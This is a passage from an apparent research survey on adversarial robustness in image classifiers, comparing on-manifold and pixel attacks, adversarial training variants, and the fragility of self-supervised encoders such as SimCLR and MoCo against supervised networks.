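Latent-space training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. The network kept 21.68% accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack, so testing with that weaker attack alone would have hidden this failure. Pixel training helped a little against the latent-space attack, raising accuracy from 0.26% to 7.23%. DMAT kept nearly all of the pixel robustness, but its accuracy under the latent-space attack was seven percentage points below that of the network trained only on such attacks. With TRADES as the base method, adding latent-space attacks raised latent robustness from 8.92% to 26.82% but lowered pixel robustness from 46.06% to 42.57%.

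Clean accuracy rose with latent-space training and fell with pixel training, as Stutz and colleagues had found on simpler images. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues use the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples to explain why the effects of adversarial training vary across architectures. They argue that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve generalisation.

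DMAT, which combines pixel and latent-space training, also did better than either alone against two attacks that none of the networks had seen in training. Under an attack that adds fog to the image, accuracy was 19.76% after pixel training, 22.39% after latent-space training and 31.78% after DMAT. Under an ℓ2 attack, the corresponding figures were 41.98%, 5.92% and 51.36%.

The 0.26% in the top row is surprisingly low. In the curve drawings of Kindermans and Staats, the strongest latent-space attack lowered accuracy by only about four points. One possible reason is that the manifold of OM-ImageNet is everything StyleGAN can produce, including distorted images that don't resemble real photographs. The manifold is exact only in the sense that the researchers know the generator. Another possible reason is that the attack keeps the original label whether or not it still fits the altered image.

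*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports a similar comparison with other generators. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on pixel attacks had 50.18% accuracy under a pixel attack and 8.51% under a latent-space attack. Training on latent-space attacks gave 3.21% and 26.66% respectively, and training on both gave 49.77% and 28.54%. On MNIST, training on both attacks gave about 96% accuracy against each. The paper's ImageNet figures repeat those from OM-ImageNet, so they are not independent confirmation.

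### Perturbing the code and the pixels together

DMAT makes two altered images and attacks each in one way. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, put both perturbations into the same image:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, ‖λ‖ ≤ η of L( f( G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ ), y )

Their generator G is a normalising flow, a network in which every step can be reversed. Every image x therefore has exactly one code, G⁻¹(x), which decodes to the same image. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), and searching for an image's code in a GAN usually finds one that decodes only to a similar image.

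Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8/255. Their full method also blends pairs of training images and their labels before the attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 |
| DMAT | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 |
| Joint attack with a GAN | 76.43 | 47.04 | 43.10 |
| Joint attack with a flow | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 |
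| Joint attack with a flow, plus blending | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 |

Training on the joint attack with a flow improved AutoAttack accuracy by almost three points over pixel training, while blending added only 0.11 points. Lau and colleagues checked whether a larger perturbation budget could explain the gain. Pixel training at 16/255 reached a similar 47.32% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy dropped to 68.91%. TRADES, which uses no generator, did better under AutoAttack than training on the joint attack. Adding the joint attack to TRADES raised its score by 0.23 points, which is too little to count as an improvement without repeated runs.

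The flow also changes what "on-manifold" means. An invertible network has as many latent dimensions as its input has pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Every possible image, even static, therefore has a latent code, so no direction is strictly off the manifold. A small change to the code probably still produces a more natural-looking image than a small change to the pixels. But the experiment is better evidence that a varied attack helps training than that on-manifold robustness gives robustness to pixel attacks.

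On OM-ImageNet, where StyleGAN supplies the latent codes, the full method scored 50.85% under a pixel attack and 23.92% under a latent-space attack. Both scores are higher than DMAT's, and the first is also higher than TRADES's 47.76%. So training against one kind of attack need not reduce robustness to the other, provided the training set includes both.

### Why training on pixel attacks neglects the manifold

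*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* offers an explanation based on a simple model. Each of two classes has a Gaussian distribution, and the classifier learns the mean and the variances. Directions with large variance stand for the manifold, and directions with little or none are off-manifold. Suppose an attacker may add any perturbation but pays a penalty of L/2 times its squared length. In a version of the problem simplified enough to solve, adversarial training multiplies the variance λ that the classifier learns in a given direction by

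1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √( 1/4 + 1/(Lλ) )

The factor is 1.02 when Lλ is 100, so training changes almost nothing, but it rises to 13.7 when Lλ is 0.1. Pixel attacks are most harmful in directions where the data barely vary, so training on them mainly makes the classifier more robust in those directions. For latent-space attacks on data that lie exactly on a manifold, λ drops out of the formula, so every on-manifold direction grows by the same factor and the off-manifold directions don't change.

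Adversarial examples made from MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Those built against a pixel-trained network had extra variance in the directions where the original images varied least, while those built against a latent-trained network had it where the images varied most. Neural networks learn more than means and variances, but the model explains why each kind of training does not protect against the other kind of attack.

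The same paper argues that on-manifold attacks are more dangerous than off-manifold ones, and tries to compare the two in the same units by giving both the same ℓ2 budget. It uses the principal directions of each class's training images instead of a generator, treating the directions with the most variance as on-manifold and those with the least as off-manifold. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 12% when the attack was limited to the top 500 directions and 22% when it was limited to the bottom 500.

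Shamir and colleagues found the opposite with autoencoders, where off-manifold attacks needed much smaller changes than on-manifold ones. The two results may not conflict, because they approximate the manifold differently. A flat space of 500 directions is far larger than a manifold with a few dozen dimensions, so most images in it are probably unrealistic. The 500-direction experiment shows that attacks along common patterns of variation are strong, but it doesn't show that realistic images cause most of the damage.

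### Errors on a manifold known exactly

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), chose data with a simple formula so that they needed no stand-in for the data manifold. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. Their attack replaces the usual projection in PGD with one that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label.

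They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the attack still found misclassified points on the spheres. The nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is geometric. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else. In 500 dimensions even this cap reaches almost to the equator, so a typical point is close to it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

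Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the share of the sphere the classifier gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1 in 100 gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million gives 0.23. Cutting errors by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the distance.

On this manifold, the only way to become much more robust is to become more accurate. The result counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, an assumption that Stutz and colleagues acknowledged was questionable. But the sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one off-manifold direction at each point, whereas photographs are thought to have a few dozen dimensions among thousands of pixels. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer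 than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. It may have missed some, but the result suggests that classifiers are much less vulnerable to on-manifold attacks when the manifold is low-dimensional, which would fit the small effect of latent-space attacks on the curve drawings.

They also trained a simpler network that could represent the perfect boundary, starting from a solution with no errors. Further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Clean training optimizes average performance, so even a very accurate classifier can drift away from a robust solution.

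### More unused dimensions, smaller perturbations

If the manifold stays the same but the space around it grows, an attacker who perturbs pixels gains more directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a version of this for two-layer networks. The data start as clusters in d dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. A distance-preserving map places them in a larger space of D dimensions, and each cluster then gets its own small random shift. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

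The key assumption is that each cluster is randomly shifted to a slightly different place off the manifold, so a point's off-manifold position reveals its class. A fully trained network uses this position to classify points, so an attacker can change its prediction by moving a point along the direction that separates the two classes' shifts. Training creates the weights that make the network fragile in this way, so they remain at convergence, unlike the leftover weights in the model of Melamed and colleagues.

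The theorem assumes that training has fully converged, the cluster centres are nearly orthogonal, and the noise is small. Under these conditions, some off-manifold perturbation flips the prediction. As g grows, the upper bound on its ℓ∞ size shrinks towards zero, while the bound on its ℓ2 length levels off. Both can happen because the same length can be spread over more coordinates. For example, an evenly spread perturbation of length 2 changes each of 784 coordinates by 0.071, but each of 307,200 coordinates by only 0.0036, which is less than one intensity level. The ℓ∞ bound for on-manifold perturbations does not shrink to zero.

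To test this on MNIST, the researchers added a grey border to every digit. A border three pixels wide raises the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,156 without adding information. Wider borders made networks easier to attack, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool them fell before levelling off, as the theorem suggests.

They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed (from 29 to 31 by one method), but the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as the resolution rose. This is weaker evidence than the results with borders, because an attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ budget can change 25 times as many values at 320 pixels as at 64. That would make the attack more effective even if the network's off-manifold weights were no worse.

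### When overlap on the manifold causes fragility off it

The argument by Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* seems to weaken the separation most. They define features that vary a lot as on-manifold and features that vary little as off-manifold. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. In those cases, the presence of a beak, which varies little, distinguishes the two.

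The derivation starts from the curvature of the loss. For logistic regression, the curvature in a direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. Let σ∥ and σ⊥ be the standard deviations on and off the manifold. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and that step size cannot be much larger than 1/σ∥² or training becomes unstable in the steep directions. Each step then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error in the on-manifold weights, but only a fraction of about σ⊥²/σ∥² in the off-manifold weights. The number of steps needed off the manifold therefore grows as

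(σ∥ / σ⊥)²

If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, the off-manifold weights need about 10,000 times as many steps.

This delay matters only if the classes overlap on the manifold. Without overlap, the on-manifold weights classify everything correctly and converge quickly. With an overlap of ν, on-manifold features alone can reduce the loss to roughly ν log 2, or about 0.007 for an overlap of 1%, because the classifier can do no better than chance where the classes overlap. Training appears finished at this loss, although the off-manifold weights are still far from their best values and the decision boundary runs close to the data.

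Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks. They also use it to explain adversarial training. Perturbing the images adds variance in every off-manifold direction, so the model learns the weights in those directions faster. Training on latent-space attacks adds no such variance, so the theory is consistent with the failure of that training against pixel attacks on OM-ImageNet.

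If slow convergence is the cause, much longer clean training should produce robust networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but measured robustness kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with KFAC, an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of clean training with the standard Adam optimiser gave about 60% accuracy at 8/255, higher than Mądry and colleagues reached with adversarial training.

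That CIFAR-10 figure is probably much too high. The attack used a single start and steps of 2/255, with only enough steps to reach the edge of the budget (four at 8/255). Thousands of epochs at near-zero loss also tend to make a network extremely confident, and Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail on such networks. AutoAttack would be a much better test, and until it or another strong attack confirms the figure, the result is weak evidence that clean training can make an image classifier robust.

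Longer training did not improve the robustness of networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the kind of decision boundary that such networks tend to learn. The standard ResNet uses batch normalisation, so longer training may not help commonly used encoders even if the theory is right. The revised paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), keeps both the central claim and the batch normalisation result.

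### Working with an approximate manifold

The networks trained on OM-ImageNet give a rough idea of how much an inexact generator affects results. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 74.72% on generated images to 67.21% on the original photographs, so the two kinds of image differ in ways that affect a classifier. Under a pixel attack on the photographs, DMAT scored 34.63% and pixel training scored 37.32%. DMAT's deficit, which was small on generated images, therefore grew to nearly three points.

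The drop in robustness was larger on CIFAR-10, where Lau and colleagues found that DMAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten points below that of plain pixel training. They attribute this to the GAN, which could not reproduce the images accurately. The result was much better with a flow, which supports their explanation. An inexact generator can also remove the gain in clean accuracy. Latent-space training raised clean accuracy on OM-ImageNet, but in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%.

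The GANs in these experiments could not reproduce real images closely, and the flow cannot exclude unrealistic ones. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can produce more realistic images than older GANs, but they would have to both reproduce real images closely and exclude unrealistic ones. Most studies of self-supervised encoders measure pixel robustness, which does not depend on a generator.

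## What makes a representation robust, and why self-supervised training does not ensure it

Robust accuracy describes an encoder and its classifier together. The robustness of the encoder alone needs a different definition.

### Robustness without labels

The usual choice is to measure how far an attacker can move the features. For an encoder f, an image x and a budget ε, the largest feature movement is

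R(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

This needs no label, so it can be estimated on unlabelled images. PGD works if it starts from a random point in the ball rather than at δ = 0, where the distance is zero and gives no direction to climb. Since PGD can miss the worst perturbation, the movement it finds is a lower bound on R(x), and a small measured movement may only mean that the attack was weak.

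An encoder with a small R(x) can still be useless, since one that gives the same output for every image has R(x) = 0. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) therefore describes a robust feature by both the lowest loss that a classifier on top of it can reach and the average of R(x).

R(x) also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by ten divides R(x) by ten, but a head with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) raises this objection to an early definition of robust features.

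Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, avoid the problem by comparing the movement with the distances between the features of different clean images. They attacked six self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all based on ResNet-50, with faint perturbations, using 50 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). For every encoder, the median distance that the attack moved an image's features exceeded 99.9% of the distances between random pairs of clean images.

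Petrov and Kwiatkowska also estimated how often a random other image has features closer to the attacked features than the original image does. This happened in only 0.04% to 0.41% of pairs, but in a dataset of 10,000 images, even 0.04% is about four images. The original was the nearest clean image to the attacked features in at most 0.1% of cases. One possible explanation for both results is that the attack pushes the features far from those of nearly all realistic images.

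### When a linear head keeps its prediction

How much movement an encoder can afford depends on the head. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a simple condition for linear heads. Suppose the head gives class j the score wⱼ · h, where h is the feature vector and wⱼ is the weight vector for that class, and suppose class y has the highest score. Its margin over class j is (w_y − wⱼ) · h. If an attack moves the features by Δ, the margin becomes

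(w_y − wⱼ) · h + (w_y − wⱼ) · Δ

The second term does the most damage when Δ points directly against w_y − wⱼ, and it then equals −‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ‖Δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as, for every other class j,

‖Δ‖ < margin / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖

For example, if the margin is 0.5 and the weight difference has length 2, the prediction stays the same as long as the features move less than 0.25. If the features never move more than 10 times as far as the input, then no input change with an ℓ2 length below 0.025 can alter the prediction. But a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, about 70 times that limit. To guarantee the prediction for all perturbations up to 8/255, the encoder would have to shrink every change to about a seventh of its length.

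This calculation shows only that robustness is not guaranteed. An attack could still fail, because the features may move less than the worst case allows, or they may move at right angles to w_y − wⱼ, which leaves the margin unchanged however far they go.

Nern and colleagues measured how many robustly classified images fail to meet the condition. They took an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 with supervised adversarial training and trained a linear head for it on CIFAR-10. The classifier had 70.9% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy, but only 13.4% of the test images met the condition. The attack failed on all of those images. The condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, since about two thirds of the images that the classifier got right under attack did not meet it.

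The same encoder can also be stable on some images and unstable on others. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained linear heads on it for three datasets. On ImageNet, the features moved by an average of 1.27.

| Images used for the later task | Average feature movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
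| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

Nern and colleagues attribute the large movements to the difference between ImageNet photographs and small images enlarged to the same size. Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was highest on CIFAR-10. A label-free measurement would have revealed it, but only if made on the images that the finished system would receive.

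### A bound that covers every later task

The linear-head condition applies to one head and one image at a time. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, wanted a quantity that could be reduced before anyone chose a task. Instead of a single feature vector, their encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution p(z|x), with a mean and a variance for each feature. A classifier then uses samples z from this distribution. Their bound is

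adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + (M/√2) · √( E [ max over x′ of KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′) ) ] )

x′ ranges over the allowed perturbations of x, and E averages over images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. M is the largest possible loss on a single prediction. The classifier can enforce this limit by giving every class a probability of at least exp(−M).

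Only the clean loss depends on the later task. The KL term needs no labels, so reducing it during pretraining lowers the bound for every task on the same distribution of images. The bound also avoids the problem of scale. Moving two means closer together reduces the divergence, but if the variances stay the same, the noise obscures the differences between images and the clean loss rises.

Suppose M = 3 and the two Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If an attack can move the mean by 0.1σ, the KL term is 0.005 and the loss can rise by at most 0.15. If the attack can move the mean by 2σ, the limit on the rise is 3, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 3 anyway. The bound is looser with more classes because M must be larger. A classifier with 1,000 classes cannot give each of them a probability above 1/1,000, so M must be at least 6.9.

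Nguyen and colleagues estimate the largest divergence with PGD, which can underestimate it, so the computed value is useful for training but does not certify that the encoder is robust. The bound also assumes that the later task uses images from the pretraining distribution, which is not true when an ImageNet encoder receives Fashion-MNIST images.

### Why ordinary training can leave features fragile

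Ordinary self-supervised training does not minimise R(x) or the KL term. The manifold account suggests why this matters:

1. The training loss depends only on the encoder's output for augmented views of realistic images.
2. These views rarely contain small worst-case noise.
3. The loss therefore puts little pressure on how the features respond to such noise, which is left to the architecture and the optimiser.
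4. A classifier built on the features inherits whatever sensitivity results.

This is an inference from the manifold account, not a theorem about real encoders. Its conclusion matches the basic experiment, in which Kim and colleagues tested a SimCLR encoder (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) with a clean linear head. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two networks trained with labels.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 budget of 0.25 |
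|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary supervised | 92.82 | 0.00 | 20.77 |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.05 | 0.08 | 22.17 |

AutoAttack could only lower SimCLR's 0.63% accuracy, so the possibility that a weaker attack overstated its robustness does not affect the conclusion. The ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is much smaller, enough to change every value in the image by about one intensity level out of 255, yet attacks within it still reduce SimCLR's accuracy to 15.3%.

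Supervised contrastive learning uses a SimCLR-style loss but treats all images of the same class as positives. It therefore has labels and no false negatives, yet it still fails under attack, so a lack of labels does not explain why these networks are fragile. All three networks trained only on unattacked images, and the argument above applies to any such training.

The experiment confirms the conclusion but not the reasons for it, so each step needs its own test. The loss clearly depends only on augmented views, because SimCLR computes it from those views, but the other steps are less certain.

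### Whether augmented views cover small worst-case noise

SimCLR's augmentations sometimes move images off the manifold. Colour distortion can turn a cat purple, and heavy blur can make an image blurrier than most real photographs. Training therefore constrains the encoder in some off-manifold directions.

But there are few of these directions. Each view depends on roughly ten random numbers, such as the position and size of the crop and the shifts in brightness and hue, whereas an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Colour distortion also changes the whole image in a coordinated way, while an adversarial perturbation can brighten one pixel and darken the next. Even an augmentation that added random noise would be unlikely to hit the worst direction, for the reason given in the earlier linear example.

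Blur is a harder case because it removes fine patterns. An encoder that gives similar features to sharp and blurred copies of a photograph cannot rely much on the fine detail in photographs. It could still respond strongly to fine patterns that photographs do not contain, since neither copy would contain them. Kim and colleagues do not list blur among their augmentations, so the 0.63% probably does not reflect the effect of blur. The standard ImageNet recipe for SimCLR includes blur, and the attack by Petrov and Kwiatkowska still moved the features of a SimCLR encoder further than 99.9% of clean distances.

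### Whether the loss leaves sensitivity open

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim for a two-layer network on artificial data. Each input mixes a few active features, out of many possible ones, with noise. Every active feature has a minimum strength, so no input contains only a trace of an extra feature. The network learns to recognise whether two noisy inputs come from the same mixture.

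A hidden neuron in this network can respond to a single feature or to a mix of several. Xing and colleagues show that many networks with mixed neurons reach the lowest clean contrastive loss possible for this kind of network, as do networks with single-feature neurons. But when an active feature switches on a mixed neuron, an attacker can change the neuron's output further by adding traces of the other features it responds to. This does not work on a single-feature neuron, which responds to no other features.

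In the supervised version of the model, the extra loss under attack grows roughly as

ε √(mk)

where k is the typical number of active features and m is the number of features that each neuron mixes. Neurons that mix nine features therefore give an attacker about three times as much influence as single-feature neurons.

This supports the argument because traces of absent features are off-manifold changes, and the clean loss is the same whether or not the network is sensitive to them. However, the proof compares the best solutions and does not determine which one training will reach. The choice of augmentation may also matter. Xing and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wen and Li in which random masking is enough to make contrastive learning separate the features.

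A network could also be smoother than its loss requires. Melamed and colleagues found that small starting weights and a penalty on large weights shrink the leftover sensitivity. Convolution may also help because it applies the same filter at every position, so a weight left unused in one image region may still be trained by another. Measurements by Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that these effects are too weak in practice.

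Even if the output z of SimCLR's projection head were perfectly stable under attack, the features h that later classifiers use could still change.

Design choices seem to affect how much sensitivity remains. Çağatan and colleagues compared three versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that uses the InfoNCE loss. Across several attacks on ImageNet, accuracy fell by an average of 71% of its clean value for the first version, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. They attribute the improvement mainly to the nonlinear projection head added in the second version and the prediction head added in the third, both used only during training. The versions also differ in their augmentations and batch sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either head.

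A contrastive loss may increase the encoder's sensitivity rather than merely fail to limit it. The loss falls when the encoder tells images apart more easily, which may make the encoder more sensitive, especially when the loss pushes apart false negatives. Faint traces of a camera lens or of file compression might also help the encoder match two crops of the same photograph. It would then learn to respond to these traces because they are useful, rather than because training left some weights unchanged.

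A more direct test is to limit how far the features move during training. When Nguyen and colleagues added their KL term to SimCLR on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy rose from 0.63% to 42.56%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.25% to 82.31%. They trained the head only on clean images, so the gain came from the encoder. They also used the attacked images as extra positives in the contrastive loss, so the KL term may not account for the whole gain.

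### Whether a head inherits the sensitivity

A head does not have to inherit every weakness of its encoder, as the gain from RoCL's adversarially trained head showed.

There is strong evidence, though, that heads trained on clean images inherit the encoder's weakness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested an attacker who has a public encoder but no access to the weights or outputs of the classifier built on it. The attacker perturbs a picture of a cat to bring its features close to those of a chosen picture of a dog, or the reverse. With MoCo v2 as the encoder, this fooled a linear classifier of cats and dogs in 34.20% of cases after three PGD steps and in 76.43% after 50. Since the attack used only the encoder, the weakness must have come through the features.

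A head trained on clean data can also inherit robustness from the pretrained network. Xing and colleagues show that this happens in their model if each of the network's hidden neurons responds to a single feature.

### Whether self-supervised encoders learn non-robust features

The manifold account treats much of this sensitivity as a side effect of training. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that images contain non-robust features, faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that classifiers learn them because they improve accuracy. As evidence, they found that classifiers trained only on such patterns still did well on ordinary test images.

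If these patterns are real properties of the images, other learning methods should be able to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this by building two altered versions of each training set. To replace each image, they started from a different image or from noise and adjusted it until a supervised network gave it nearly the same features as the original. They used an ordinary network to make the non-robust dataset, whose images carry mostly noise-like patterns, and an adversarially trained network to make the robust dataset, whose images show recognisable shapes.

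They then trained new encoders on each dataset, fitted linear heads and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. The table gives this accuracy as a share of the same learning method's accuracy after training on natural images. The data are from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Learning method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
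| SimCLR | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust patterns were useful for supervised learning but nearly useless for SimCLR. Li and colleagues conclude that they are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features of the images. On CIFAR-10, the difference was smaller, with SimCLR scoring 0.791 on the robust dataset and 0.433 on the non-robust one. If SimCLR normally reaches about 90% accuracy, 0.433 of that is about 39%, well above the 10% expected by chance, so the patterns seem to carry some information that SimCLR can use. The low scores may also be partly due to SimCLR's colour distortion, which could destroy faint patterns before they reach the encoder. This explanation fits the diffusion model less well, since it learns by removing noise from images and does not need to match distorted views.

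Li and colleagues also tested whether attacks carry over between learning methods. Adversarial examples made for one supervised network often fooled supervised networks with other architectures, but they mostly failed against networks trained with a different learning method, even when the architecture was the same. Attacks that raised the contrastive loss had a limited effect on the classification loss, and vice versa. This may be a problem for adversarial training without labels, because an encoder trained to resist one kind of attack may remain exposed to the other.

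Self-supervised encoders are still not safe. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from self-supervised models, and these did not transfer to other learning methods either. Self-supervised encoders seem to have their own weaknesses instead of those found in supervised encoders.

Ordinary training on images without non-robust patterns did not produce robust networks, which suggests that these patterns are not the only source of fragility. Li and colleagues trained networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10, with those patterns removed, and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual budget. Supervised learning reached 3.52% robust accuracy, and the weakest of the four learning methods reached 0.23%. These results are consistent with the manifold account, since one would expect them if clean training leaves the response to worst-case noise largely unconstrained.

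## Whether self-supervised models are more or less vulnerable than supervised ones

Neither self-supervised nor supervised networks are reliably robust when trained without adversarial examples. One kind might still be more fragile than the other, and two studies disagree about which, although their measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found that contrastive encoders lose more of their accuracy under attack than supervised networks do, and attributed this to false negatives. Çağatan and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet.

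### The argument from false negatives

Gupta and colleagues argue in three steps:

1. False negatives make contrastive learning spread individual images evenly over the feature space.
2. An even spread leaves the classes poorly separated.
3. Poor separation makes a classifier easier to attack.

The first step relies on a proof by Wang and Isola (2020), which treats each image as a point on a sphere of radius 1 because cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector. They showed that, with a very large number of negatives, the contrastive loss splits into two terms. One pulls the views of an image together, and the other pushes all images apart until they cover the sphere evenly. In SimCLR the second term also pushes apart images of the same class, whereas supervised contrastive learning spreads out only the classes.

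The proof concerns the projection head's output z, and the features h that classifiers use need not be spread as evenly.

The second step uses a loose argument about surface area. If the sphere has area A, and there are C classes and N training images, each class gets an area of A/C and each image gets A/N. Gupta and colleagues measure class separation as the average distance between images of different classes, divided by the average distance between images of the same class. They treat A/C as the first distance and A/N as a minimum for the second, so the ratio is at most N/C. In supervised contrastive learning, images of the same class can in principle all map to a single point, so the ratio has no upper limit.

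This argument treats areas as distances, and it does not distinguish the gap between neighbouring images from the average distance within a class. For CIFAR-10, the limit N/C is 50,000/10 = 5,000. Gupta and colleagues measured ratios of 1.19 for the self-supervised encoder and 1.98 for the supervised contrastive one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a limit of 5,000 cannot explain a ratio of 1.19.

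A different calculation supports the second step better. Suppose two classes each fill one half of a sphere in 128 dimensions, evenly and without overlap. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the average cosine similarity is only about 0.005 within a class and −0.005 between classes. The average distances differ by about half a percent, so a perfectly even spread keeps the ratio close to 1 even when the classes don't overlap.

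The third step is the weakest. Gupta and colleagues reason that adversarial examples exist because images lie close to a decision boundary in feature space, so better separated classes should be safer. But the distance to the boundary matters only relative to how far an attack can move the features. In the earlier linear example with 1,000 constant coordinates, a change of 0.01 per coordinate flipped the prediction even though all points of a class were identical and the separation ratio was therefore infinite.

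Çağatan and colleagues checked this step by measuring distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 for their seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised network. They found no meaningful correlation between these distances and robustness.

### Controlled runs on CIFAR

Gupta and colleagues ran a careful comparison on CIFAR, training ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with each of three losses and averaging the results over five runs. The augmentations were the same, except that the cross-entropy networks used weaker colour distortion. The table gives accuracy in percent.

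| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 budget of 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised | 92.7 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
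| CIFAR-100, self-supervised | 68.9 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised encoder came last in every column and also lost the largest share of its clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 networks of Kim and colleagues ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also concludes that adding labels to contrastive learning improves robustness.

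Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 roughly tests the role of false negatives. With 100 classes, about one negative in 100 is false, compared with one in ten on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the self-supervised encoder's relative drop was 11 points larger than the supervised contrastive network's on CIFAR-10, but only 3 points larger on CIFAR-100. This fits the theory, although a harder task might also shrink the difference.

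The results for the two supervised networks fit this explanation less well. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive learning did worse than cross-entropy under five of the six attack settings, even though it has no false negatives and pulls examples of the same class together.

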